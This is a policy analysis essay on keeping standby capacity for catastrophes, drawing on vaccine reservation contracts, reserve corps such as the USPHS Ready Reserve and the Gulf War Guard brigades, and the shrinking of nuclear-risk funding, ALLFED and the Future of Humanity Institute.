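Regular demand may still be too small to exercise the reserved capacity. In October 2025 the EU signed a contract under which 14 countries can buy up to 4 million doses from HIPRA over two years, with no minimum, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs joint procurement contract for COVID-19 vaccines* (2025). HaDEA's list of contracts doesn't give HIPRA's reserved volume, but at the network's average price, HIPRA's fee would reserve about 18 million doses a year. The EU contract would use only a small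 part of a reserve that size, at most 2 million doses a year on average, although HIPRA has other customers and the average price may not apply to it.

Experience at one plant also does not automatically carry over to a company's other plants. Emergent had made an anthrax vaccine for the US government for years at a plant in Michigan, but this did not prevent the failures in Baltimore. A plant that makes one familiar product all year gets little practice at learning to make a new one. If its production lines are full, it also has to delay other medicines to fill an emergency order. Reig Jofre limits this problem by reserving no more than 30% of its Barcelona plant's yearly capacity for such orders.

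Drills could fill some of the gaps. A buyer could ask each plant to make a small batch of an unfamiliar vaccine every two years and pay part of the fee only if the batch passed its quality tests. This would test technology transfer directly. Drills would be expensive, because they would use up materials and production time that could have gone to products for sale. A small batch also would not show that the plant could make millions of doses. Even so, 5% of EU FAB's budget would provide €8 million a year for drills.

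HERA is also trying arrangements that depend less on a sudden switch. In 2026, it announced a three-year, €34 million pilot for medical gloves and masks. Manufacturers would hold stocks that the EU has first right to buy, and would then either replace what it bought or reserve enough capacity to make the same amount. The stocks would cover the first weeks of a crisis while factories increase production. Gloves and masks suit this method because, unlike a vaccine for a new disease, they are useful against almost any infection.

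RAMP UP, a voluntary network that HERA began to set up in 2026, is a low-cost option. Companies join for free and tell HERA what they make, where they make it and how much more they could produce. HERA pays them no fee and uses the network to learn whom to approach and to prepare procedures in advance. This could save weeks of searching, but the companies' estimates of their own spare capacity are likely to be even less reliable than a promise backed by a contract.

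The most encouraging example of keeping standby capacity well practised is DURABLE, a network of laboratories that studies new pathogens. HERA pays €25 million for it over four years, which per year is about 4% of the cost of EU FAB. Its scientists can practise on smaller outbreaks, which happen all the time. According to the European Commission, they helped to characterise a new strain of mpox and developed a test that health workers used to track it in Burundi. The Commission is praising a project it funds, but the work responded to a real outbreak and used many of the skills that a larger one would require.

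A research core could practise in the same way. A food-resilience team could advise governments during regional crop failures or export bans, and a nuclear-risk team could advise them during a crisis between two nuclear powers. This would keep the teams' models and contacts in use, but it would not teach the teams to grow quickly. A donor could test whether they can by occasionally paying a core of five people to take on five temporary researchers for two months and produce a plan to a deadline. At ALLFED's cost per researcher, the extra staff would cost roughly $67,000.

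## Reserve corps and emergency teams

A reserve corps is a roster of trained people who work elsewhere and agree to come if called up in an emergency. Their employers pay their salaries and may keep their skills in use, so the donor pays only for a small staff and some training. A donor who cannot afford five full-time researchers might still be able to afford a roster of 40 reservists.

### The parts of a reserve

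The standing staff keep the roster current, check qualifications, organise training and watch for emergencies. One or two people may be enough, but without them the roster soon goes out of date.

Reservists also need release agreements with their employers. A lecturer who promises to leave work at two days' notice may find that the university won't allow it. US law protects the civilian jobs of military reservists while they serve. Members of a private reserve have no such protection, so each has to agree with their employer in advance how long they can be away, who will pay them and who will do their normal work.

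The US Public Health Service Commissioned Corps, a uniformed service of doctors, nurses and other health professionals, has a part-time branch called the Ready Reserve Corps. Its members are paid for drill weekends and for two weeks of training a year (USPHS Commissioned Corps, 2022). The U.S. Code's *Deployment readiness* requires the government to check every member's readiness each year and allows it to discipline anyone who refuses a call-up. If a member of a private reserve refuses, the reserve can do little more than remove them from its roster.

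Finally, a reserve needs a rule about who can activate it and on what evidence. If the threshold is too low, employers will lose patience with false alarms, and if it is too high, the reservists will arrive late. In the Public Health Service, someone first requests assistance and officials then evaluate the need, according to the USPHS Commissioned Corps' *RDB Activation Process*. This works for a hurricane because a state governor knows that help is needed. For a danger that few others are watching, a reserve needs its own people to watch for it.

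A rota can make constant readiness easier to bear. The USPHS Commissioned Corps' *Rotational roster schedule* puts each response team on call for one month in every five until August 2027.

### Three Guard brigades in the Gulf War

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a hard test of the US Army's reserves. The Army had left some divisions a brigade short, planning to fill the gap in wartime with part-time soldiers from the National Guard. When two of these divisions left for the Gulf in August and September, the Army sent full-time brigades with them instead. In November and December it called up three Guard brigades of about 4,000 soldiers each, but none of them reached the Gulf.

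The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into what had gone wrong. These figures come from its report *National Guard* (1991), which includes the Defense Department's reply.

| Measure | Days |
|---|---|
| Training the brigades' own commanders thought they needed | 28 or 40 |
| Training in the plans that full-time Army trainers then drew up | 91 to 135 |
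| Time until the Army declared the first brigade ready | 90 |
| Average time for other Guard brigades and groups to leave for the Gulf | 31 |
| Average time for other Guard battalions to leave for the Gulf | 33 |

The Army judged the first brigade ready at about the time the fighting stopped. The second finished its training, but the Army sent it home without deciding whether it was ready, and the third went home before its final exercise.

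The commanders had relied on evaluations of their units' two-week annual training, which was often unrealistic. At one outdated firing range, the targets never moved, so tank crews learned their locations and got little practice at finding targets. Civilian employees maintained most of the tanks in peacetime, and many of the brigades' own mechanics could not diagnose faults. Supply staff in one brigade ordered parts for an older tank model than the brigade used. About a third of the soldiers needed dental treatment or corrections to their dental records before they could deploy.

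Preparing the brigades also took nearly 9,000 full-time soldiers, or about two for every three reservists. One active division had so many of its officers and sergeants training the Guard that it could run only individual training for its own soldiers. A small research core would face the same problem if its reservists arrived unprepared, because the few people who know the subject best would spend the first weeks of the emergency teaching them.

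The terms of service caused some of the delay. When the crisis began, the law let the government keep these reservists on active duty for at most 180 days, and training and shipping would have used up much of that time. Congress extended the limit for combat units in November, and the Defense Department announced the call-up three days later. Reservists can be of almost no use if their release agreements are too short to cover training and travel as well as the work itself.

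The Defense Department thought GAO had overstated the problems. It pointed out that 297 other Guard units, with about 37,000 soldiers, had deployed successfully, including 12 hospitals and two artillery brigades. It also said it had never meant to deploy the three combat brigades in the first days of a crisis. Larger combat units generally take longer to prepare because thousands of people have to practise moving and fighting together, while a nurse or a lorry driver can practise much of their wartime job at work.

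GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that many reserve medical staff were unfit or untrained and that the Army's records of doctors and nurses were incomplete and out of date. Many who were supposed to deploy did not. If the ground war had lasted much longer, the Army would have been poorly prepared to treat its wounded.

GAO's *National Guard* (1998) reports that the full-time brigades sent to the Gulf in place of Guard brigades were more proficient by almost every objective measure, and that the Guard brigades did not catch up during their months of training.

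The Army then changed how it trained Guard brigades, but GAO's *Army National Guard* (1995) still found them unlikely to be ready within 90 days. Another GAO report, *Army National Guard*, found that five years later commanders were still estimating that they could be ready in 42 days or less, although the evidence pointed to 70 to 80. Some brigade officials said they felt pressure to give the lower figure because a higher one would bring a poor readiness rating. All three Gulf War brigades later served in Iraq, after several months of preparation.

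A donor should be sceptical of a reserve's own estimate of its readiness, particularly if funding depends on that estimate. A more informative test would be for an outsider to call up the reservists without warning once a year and record how many arrive and what they can do.

### Public health reserves

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 abolished the Public Health Service's reserve, and many willing officers lost their commissions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *If This Group Loses Funding, Health Emergencies Will Get a Lot Worse*. Congress authorised a replacement, the Ready Reserve, in March 2020, after COVID-19 had begun spreading in the United States. The USPHS Commissioned Corps says the new reserve commissioned its first officers in July 2021, so the country went through the first 16 months of the emergency without it.

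The new reserve then ran out of money. In June 2024 it had 95 members out of a permitted 400, according to *Public Health Service Officers, Advocates Team Up to Support Ready Reserve* by MOAA, an association of military officers. Members had earlier filled clinical posts on Indian reservations, supported the Coast Guard and helped Afghan refugees, but now they were inactive and could not hold drills. The service had also stopped recruiting. MOAA was campaigning for a bill to fund the reserve, and senators were asking for at least $32 million. The ROA, which represents reservists, asked for $28 million for 2025 and warned that the programme would otherwise disappear.

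If $32 million paid for all 400 reservists, each would cost $80,000 a year, about as much as a full-time researcher at ALLFED. Some of the money would presumably go to set-up and deployments, but a reserve with drills and benefits may not be cheap. On the page with its on-call schedule for 2025 to 2027, the Commissioned Corps still lists the Ready Reserve among the groups it can deploy, but it does not say how many reservists are available.

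The Medical Reserve Corps is far larger and cheaper per person. It has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 local units, according to the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the federal agency that oversees it. ASPR had $6.24 million for the corps in fiscal year 2026, or about $24 per volunteer. Local health departments and other sponsors bear further costs.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders of reserve corps units and state coordinators in six states and Puerto Rico. Leaders in four of these places said that pandemic activities such as mass vaccination clinics would have been impossible without volunteers. One volunteer worked at 70 clinics. When a wildfire destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021, units moved quickly from pandemic work to the shelters because they already had a working structure. On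 Maui, the local unit had no leader when fires struck in 2023. Volunteers took over the role, and units on other Hawaiian islands sent help.

Many of the volunteers joined only after the emergency began. One Illinois unit grew from 200 volunteers to about 2,000 during the pandemic, then shrank to about 220. A Vermont unit grew from 35 to about 85, then fell to 45. Some volunteers left because they were exhausted, some had less free time once normal work resumed, and others wanted to serve only in another emergency of that kind. The small peacetime units were therefore most useful as a structure that newcomers could join. Their leaders also found that processing applications and checking professional licences was slow, so a reserve may gain more from a fast way to admit people than from a longer roster.

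The official headcount of 260,000 is a rough guide to how many people have signed up, and an even less reliable guide to how many would come if called. About 70% of units' volunteer counts had no date for their last update. In 41% of the units GAO could compare, the count did not change from 2020 to 2023, although leaders described large rises and falls. ASPR could not tell whether those units had stayed the same size or had stopped updating their figures.

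A reserve can face cuts even if it costs little to maintain. The White House has tried more than once to end federal funding for the programme. NACCHO, which represents local health departments, reported that the president's 2026 budget request would eliminate it. Congress kept the $6.24 million, but the 2027 request again proposed no funding.

The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a looser arrangement called the Global Health Emergency Corps, which it began building in 2023. Countries keep their own emergency staff, and the corps tries to connect their leaders, set common standards and coordinate teams that cross borders. It has no central roster or budget to compare directly with those of the American reserves. In April 2025, WHO tested the arrangement in a two-day exercise in which 15 countries dealt with an outbreak of an invented virus. The exercise gave officials practice at working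 together but did not test how many doctors hospitals would release in a real pandemic.

### Counting the same people twice

A reserve's roster can greatly overstate the extra help available, because reservists may be needed in their ordinary jobs during an emergency. A hospital nurse who joins a medical reserve appears in both organizations' staffing plans but can work for only one of them during a pandemic.

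The National Disaster Medical System is the main US reserve of civilian medical staff for federal emergencies. Its members work for the government only when called up. The health department wanted 6,290 members but had 3,667 in December 2019, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020). By late March 2020, it had deployed about 1,200 of them in response to COVID-19.

The department knew that many members would be unavailable at any given time, so it assigned 85 positions to each disaster medical team to send out 35 people. This meant it could fill a team if about 41% came. But it could not explain in detail how it had chosen 85, and it had not considered a nationwide emergency.

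Suppose an 85-person team must send 35 people to a disaster, and half its members can leave their jobs in an ordinary week. About 42 could go to a hurricane, which is more than enough. If a pandemic leads hospitals to keep half of those 42, only 21 could go, leaving the team 14 short. Absences during a hurricane in one state depend mainly on individual circumstances, and teams from other states can help. In a pandemic, hospitals everywhere may refuse to release staff at the same time, so adding teams of the same kind helps much less than planners expect.

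Even a full team may add little to the country's total capacity. A nurse who travels from Ohio to New York gives New York one more nurse and leaves Ohio with one fewer. This helps if New York is overwhelmed and Ohio is quiet, but may achieve nothing if both are overwhelmed. Retired nurses do add to the total, as do people whose usual work can wait, such as medical school teachers and surgeons whose hospitals have postponed routine operations.

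One reserve may also rely on another that draws on the same people. During the 2017 hurricanes, the health department ran short of medical reservists and turned to the Defense Department. Many military reserve doctors also work in civilian hospitals, so a larger call-up could take staff from the places that need them. Deploying full-time officers causes a similar problem. The Heritage Foundation points out that many members of the Commissioned Corps already treat patients in prisons and on Indian reservations, and sending them elsewhere leaves those patients with fewer staff.

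Double counting is also likely in catastrophic-risk fields because they are small. In a pandemic, biosecurity researchers on a private reserve's roster might already be advising governments. If an AI system caused the emergency, AI safety researchers might be fully occupied at their own organisations. Two donors could each fund a reserve and learn only in the emergency that both relied on the same 20 people. To avoid this, a reserve could ask each member what they would be doing in a given emergency if nobody called them up, and count only those whose usual work could wait.

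### ALERT and Sentinel

In 2022, the founders of Epidemic Forecasting, a research group that had advised legislators and international bodies during COVID-19, proposed a reserve for catastrophic risks called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. ("Longtermist" refers to the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) By their own account, Epidemic Forecasting was effective only because its core members already knew one another. It was often most short of people who could both manage projects and understand research, and the founders thought it would have been much more effective if its members had trained together beforehand.

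The proposed ALERT team would recruit 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. The reservists would form teams of 5 to 10 and practise together for one or two weeks every year. A dormant organisation would already have a bank account, legal status and managers on call, so that it could hire people and spend money at once. Its first employee would watch for emergencies, keep the organisation in order and run the exercises. ALERT would respond to events such as a pandemic or a massive solar storm, and leave local natural disasters to the many organisations that specialise in them.

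The organisers assembled a board and a list of about 40 volunteers but had no staff at that point. *ALERT*, a later appeal on the funding website Manifund, says that several people took up the project at various times and then gave up when other things in their lives intervened. It describes recruiting reservists as easy and carrying out the plan as difficult. It proposes finding out which volunteers could join immediately and having them ask their bosses for permission to leave work in an emergency. ALERT therefore had willing volunteers, but it still lacked firm agreements to release them from work and someone whose job was to keep the project going.

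By a rough estimate, a working reserve of 40 people might cost about $220,000 a year, or $5,500 per reservist, plus travel. Ten days of training each would take 400 working days, or about 1.7 years of one person's time, which comes to about $140,000 at ALLFED's rate of $80,000 a year. The rest would pay for one full-time organiser. If only 41% came when called, as the federal medical teams allow for, the cost would be about $13,000 for each person who came, still about a sixth of the cost of a full-time researcher. Volunteers might train for free, but their employers or families would then bear some of the cost.

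The *Sentinel Funding Memo* describes how Sentinel decides when to alert an emergency response team. A foresight team follows current events and estimates the chance that they will lead to a large-scale catastrophe. If the risk looks high enough, it alerts the response team and keeps sending it forecasts. The foresight team has published weekly round-ups of global risks with its forecasters' estimates, so it practises its main task regularly. Outsiders can also check whether events it rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. They cannot check the response team this way because its value depends on what it does after an alert.

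The funding memo argues that much of the opportunity to reduce catastrophic risks may come during a crisis, when people know far more about the danger than they could have years earlier. Its example of what private citizens can do is VaccinateCA, a project that began in January 2021. Volunteers phoned pharmacies and hospitals in California to ask whether they had COVID-19 vaccine, then published the answers. The memo credits the project with saving thousands of lives by providing this information better than the US government did.

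But neither VaccinateCA nor Epidemic Forecasting grew out of a standing reserve. In a crisis that everyone can see, capable people may organise themselves, and a reserve would then save only the time they spend finding one another and opening a bank account. That could still matter if the first few weeks are decisive. A reserve would be more useful before the public notices a crisis, when few people would volunteer on their own. It would then depend heavily on a lookout like Sentinel's, and on reservists willing to leave their jobs because of a forecast that may well be wrong.

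### Work that suits a reserve

Clinical care and logistics suit reservists, as long as their usual employers can spare them. Nurses, pharmacists and warehouse managers practise their skills every day, and an organiser can give a newcomer a useful task within hours. A food-resilience reserve could include people who run grain stores, ports or food factories. They would know how to move and process food after a disaster, even if they had never studied nuclear winter.

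Short bursts of analysis also work if someone can divide the problem into pieces. In 2020 British academics in an improvised project called RAMP reviewed hundreds of new COVID-19 papers within days of their release to help the civil service. Statisticians, forecasters and programmers could do something similar in a food crisis. They would need a current model or database and a manager who knows which questions matter, so even a few permanent staff are very valuable.

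A reserve corps is poorly suited to long research projects. Two weeks a year is too little time to maintain a model of harvests after a nuclear war, and reservists who ran an outdated model in an emergency would have trouble judging its results.

Trusted contacts abroad are even harder to maintain part-time. A retired diplomat may bring useful contacts for a few years, but officials change posts, and getting to know their successors takes regular visits and conversations, which make up most of the work of a permanent job.

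A reserve also depends on other employers to keep its members' skills in use. Crop scientists will keep modelling harvests whether or not anyone funds research on nuclear winter, so a donor can hire much of the skill it needs cheaply when the need arises. But few employers outside the field need people who can plan how to feed a country after a nuclear war. If the field closes, those specialists will move to other work and lose practice, much as submarine designers do when they spend more than a year on support work. A donor who wants to keep that expertise has to pay some of them to keep using it.

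The two designs can be combined. Two permanent researchers and 20 reservists who train for ten days a year would cost about $230,000, compared with $400,000 for five permanent researchers. The two permanent researchers could maintain the models and contacts, and if 41% of the reservists came in an emergency, the team would have ten people. Five permanent researchers would do more work in a normal year and lose less if one left.

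## Existential-risk fields that have already shrunk

Reservists are of little use without some permanent staff to join, and several small fields have already lost many of theirs. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, stopped funding work on nuclear risk because its programme was not reaching its goals. The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the early research on existential risk took place, after a long conflict between the institute and its faculty. ALLFED lost most of its main donor's support in 2025 and then half its team. Of these three cases, only ALLFED's cut followed from a donor's turn toward AI safety.

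### MacArthur's exit from nuclear risk

The MacArthur Foundation provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Between 2015 and 2020 it put $100 million into a "big bet", a fixed-term programme to stop the production and stockpiling of materials for nuclear weapons. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* says it decided to leave because it could not see how the programme would reach its goals in the time available, and does not cite AI as a reason.

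Other donors had been leaving for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur vice-president who counted 75 foundations making international security grants in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the following decade. Arms control scholars survived the 1990s partly by changing how they described their work. According to Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, those who tied their expertise to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries kept their funding while the wider field contracted.

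The amount of money the field lost when MacArthur left is uncertain. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a grants database to estimate that private funding averaged about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's grants at around $20 million a year from 2015. Single years differ widely from the average, and the yearly totals listed in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, peaked in 2018 and had fallen by two-thirds by 2021. Large multi-year grants probably explain some of the swings, and the latest totals may have been incomplete. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives a figure of about $45 million for 2026.

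| Period | Philanthropic funding per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020, average | $47 million | Toma |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* |
| After 2023, forecast | $42 million | Toma |
| 2026 | about $45 million | Longview Philanthropy |

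The first and last figures are almost the same, even though Longview says nobody fully replaced MacArthur's money. Inflation explains part of this. American prices rose by about a third between the two estimates, so $45 million in 2026 buys roughly what $34 million did at the time of the first, a real fall of more than a quarter. The two estimates may also count different grants. Gross estimates $40 million to $50 million but expects funding to drop now that MacArthur has left, and Ben Todd's earlier estimate was only about $30 million. Funding has probably fallen by between a quarter and a half in real terms.

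### The donors who came in

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, was the main new funder. In 2022 it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grant-making at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade, and it now has four full-time nuclear grantmakers. Robichaud's move preserved some of the relationships between researchers and funders in the field.

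Carnegie, by then the largest private funder in the area, organised a group of donors in 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge (which advises entrepreneurs on giving), the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The group's funding is at most about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and the members would presumably have spent some of it on nuclear work anyway.

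The group's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and it funded 12 of them for $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million in total, so the group funded about 8% of the work it thought promising. Many people evidently still want to do this research, but it is unclear how many of them are specialists who would otherwise leave, since anyone at a university or think tank could apply.

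The new money is also less flexible. MacArthur gave several years of general support, which an organisation could use to pay a specialist between projects, whereas the consortium funds specific projects. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably start at $500,000, but nine of the twelve were smaller. A grant of $450,000 might pay three people to study one subject for a year or two, after which they need another grant. For a donor who wants to keep a core, project grants are a poor substitute for flexible support even if the totals match, because staff have to follow whatever subject donors currently favour. Three of the first twelve projects, for example, deal with nuclear weapons or escalation in space.

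### A core that nobody agreed to maintain

Before it stopped funding the nuclear field, the MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million over three years on a last round of grants, or roughly $10 million a year, down from $15 million. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes the four parts of this round. The largest, called "Preserve", gave $12.8 million in flexible support to ten "anchor" organisations that the foundation regarded as the field's infrastructure. The foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* names some of the organisations it wanted to sustain, including the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Stimson Center and Harvard's Managing the Atom research project.

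Of the three cases, this comes closest to a deliberately chosen core, but MacArthur chose organisations, not skills or a number of people. It did not work out which specialists would be hardest to replace, as RAND did for submarine designers. It also did not arrange for anyone to pay for upkeep once its grants ended, so each organisation had to find new donors. Nearly half found at least some replacement money during the period, but most of the ten still doubted that they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

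The evaluators interviewed 68 people and finished in July 2024, just as the last grants were running out. They could therefore record worries and early departures, but not what happened after the money was gone. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from its start and tell grantees plainly what will happen.

### What the nuclear field lost and kept

In 2022 Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She had worked in the field for more than 15 years and was urging donors to step in, so she had reasons to stress the danger. Neither she nor the evaluators counted departures, but a few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had put $5.5 million of its last grants into bringing new kinds of people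 into the field as jobs there were disappearing.

Meanwhile the same people had led the field for decades. RAND recommended a spread of ages among submarine designers, but a field that loses its newest members first is left with mostly older ones. Gross, a young professional in the field, worries that the inspectors, analysts and diplomats who learned their trade under arms control treaties are getting old, but also thinks that much institutional knowledge remains. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, which removed one of the main places to learn verification. More philanthropy could not have prevented that.

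The field's written knowledge has fared better. The evaluators considered publications and accumulated knowledge the field's main strength, and a funding cut does not erase them. But keeping them current costs money. China, for example, is adding about 100 warheads a year, and the consortium is paying VERTIC, a British research centre, $473,500 to estimate the state of the Chinese programme from open sources.

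Some of the relationships abroad have new sponsors. MacArthur used part of its final funding to sustain diplomatic dialogues, and Longview now pays for unofficial talks that keep experts and former officials, and sometimes serving ones, in contact while governments are not negotiating. The consortium gave $440,000 to Inter Mediate for work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals and $190,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for work on relations between China and the West. Because the trust in this work is between individuals, it may be lost if a new sponsor does not keep the same people in touch.

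Few organisations seem to have disappeared outright. Toma wrote that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge. She counted both among the field's more creative groups, so the merger may have been a gain. The evaluation's summary reports no closures among the ten anchor organisations up to mid-2024.

Some people in the field thought it needed a shock. Toma described donors who keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough money to survive but too little to do much. She had closed an organisation herself and suggested that others consider merging or winding down. Some grantees also hoped a shake-up would help. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, blame part of the funding crisis on a shortage of new ideas and new people, and on a failure to adapt when policy changed.

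Founders Pledge paid for research on whether the shortfall in nuclear security funding might do little harm. Its *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* estimated the shortfall at over $7 million a year and pointed out that donors could spend that sum better elsewhere if no important project was in danger. In the resulting study, Toma put the gap at about $5 million and argued strongly for more funding, but she left it to donors to find out which organisations were most at risk and whether their work was any good. Donors would need this information to choose a core, and it was still missing a year after the announcement.

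Private money is also a small part of the total. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction, more than 150 times what MacArthur gave. But government money can only partly replace MacArthur's, because private donors can fund talks that officials are not allowed to hold, as well as criticism of government policy.

MacArthur's behaviour after its announcement is evidence about the chance of recall, the p in the break-even rule. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with its threats to use nuclear weapons, gave MacArthur about as clear a reason to reconsider as it could have had. Yet MacArthur made its final nuclear grants that year and let the programme end in 2024, though its own evaluation said that it was leaving at "a sensitive moment". For MacArthur, p seems to have been close to zero. What money did return came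 from Longview, Carnegie and their partners, who could draw on the organisations MacArthur had helped to keep going. A donor who is leaving a field for good may therefore still create option value by paying for a core, but other donors will get the benefit, so it makes sense to involve them before choosing what to keep.

### ALLFED with half its team

ALLFED's financial problems began before donors turned to AI. In its annual review, ALLFED (2022) reported that its funding had worsened because of events at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse that year also ended its founders' charitable giving. A year later, ALLFED (2023) was seeking $300,000 to $500,000 for research, up to $100,000 for policy work and $160,000 to $250,000 for technology trials.

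The larger cut came when the Survival and Flourishing Fund shifted toward AI safety, which Denkenberger and his colleagues learned of at the end of 2024. ALLFED says most funders of catastrophic-risk work have made the same shift since 2024, while others have been trying to fill the gap in global health left by USAID, the American aid agency. Open Philanthropy had never given ALLFED a grant, so its absence was not a withdrawal caused by a shift to AI. When ALLFED asked it about the emergency appeal, it replied that there was no fit.

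Neither appeal gives a headcount or a total budget, but both can be roughly estimated. If $800,000 would have saved half the budget, the full budget was perhaps $1.6 million a year. At $80,000 per researcher, that would pay for about 20 people before the cut and ten after it. The true numbers could easily be a third higher or lower, since the appeal also covered some new trials and costs per person vary. By the same rough estimate, up to half of the remaining team lacked secure funding in November 2025, when ALLFED was still $400,000 short.

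ALLFED's team shrank to what its remaining income would cover. Nobody chose ten people, or any other number, as the smallest team from which it could grow again. Its managers did choose what to protect within that limit, and the prices they put on further work give some idea of what gets cut first.

| Work that depended on new donations | Cost |
|---|---|
| Student project on running cars as a source of power | $30,000 |
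| Critical infrastructure policy in the European Union | $60,000–80,000 |
| Research on nuclear war combined with the loss of industry | $80,000 |
| Plans to protect vital sectors in an extreme pandemic | $80,000 |
| Food resilience strategy for Australia | $90,000–130,000 |
| Growing crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter | $100,000 |
| Field trial of crops and of expanding farmland | $200,000–600,000 |

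A small team can write papers and brief officials, but a single field trial could cost more than ALLFED needed to keep its core for the year. A food-resilience core is therefore likely to calculate how crops would grow in the cold and dark without growing any, so its members would never find out whether their ideas work.

Research output has held up so far. ALLFED released 16 papers in 2025 and had submitted 16 in 2024. This is only weak evidence that the cut did no harm, because a paper usually takes a year or more to write and publish, and the larger team would have done much of the work on the 2025 papers. Output in 2027 will be a better measure. In late 2025, several food-security projects were on hold, and an economic model meant to bring the different strands of work together was unfinished. Unlike a published paper, an unfinished model may be of no use to anyone except the people who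 were building it.

The smaller team also made new contacts in 2025. It worked with federal bodies in Australia, contributed to a policy circular on cooperation in Southeast Asia and began work in Brazil. That is impressive for a charity that was losing half its staff, but it left fewer people to cover more countries, on top of the British, Argentine and Nordic officials from the year before.

Estimates of the work's value disagree, so it is unclear how much the world lost. ALLFED cites the charity researchers CEARCH, who rate campaigns for government preparation against nuclear and volcanic winters as around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. It also quotes the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who disagreed strongly with ALLFED's own estimates of its impact but found the case for having some organisation in the area fairly solid. A donor who shares Sempere's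 view might accept a smaller ALLFED but still object to closing it.

Neighbouring fields can take over some of the research. The nuclear consortium gave the University of Wisconsin–Madison $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war, more than ALLFED was asking for to keep its core. Longview will also consider proposals on the consequences of nuclear use and the resilience of civilisation. But ALLFED mainly works out how people would eat after a war, and a model of the war's effects is only the starting point for that. It says no other organisation works exclusively on preventing such a collapse of the food supply.

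Individual donors are unlikely to close the gap. One group offered to match gifts up to $20,000. The largest gift anyone mentioned under the emergency appeal was about $6,000, and ALLFED would need nearly 70 gifts of that size each year to raise $400,000.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, bringing together philosophers, scientists and others to study the largest dangers to humanity, including AI and engineered pandemics. From 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that its website was reduced that day to a short statement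 blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, suggests that FHI should have put more effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty. Neither a loss of interest among donors nor a turn toward AI, on which FHI had worked for years, caused the closure. Most of this account comes from FHI's own people. Sandberg, who spent many years at the institute, acknowledges that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty might well describe the conflict differently.

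Because of the hiring freeze, FHI could not replace people who left, and it shrank for several years before it closed. Many of them found posts where they could continue their work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, had become independent in 2021. Allan Dafoe, who had led it, went to Google DeepMind. Cassidy Nelson, from the biosecurity group, joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Toby Ord moved to an AI governance programme, also at Oxford. Anders Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Bostrom set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

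The growth of AI safety deprived ALLFED of its main source of money, but it helped FHI's AI researchers find work elsewhere. Donors and companies wanted people who had thought about advanced AI for a decade, and FHI had trained a good number of them. Biosecurity also had its own donors. There were fewer obvious places to continue FHI's broader research, which compared many hazards or examined humanity's prospects over very long periods. Bostrom and Sandberg have carried on with some of it, but they now work in different countries, and neither has an institute like FHI where they can train successors.

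Sandberg, with help from former colleagues, wrote a report on what FHI had done, what it had learned and what he thought should come next. Oxford's research archive received it on 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed, and catalogues it as an oral history and research summary by the Future of Humanity Institute (2024). The shutdown was documented on a very small budget, and the report is more than most closed research groups leave behind. Someone founding a similar institute could learn from it how FHI chose its questions and where it went wrong with its university, but would still have to find people to staff it.

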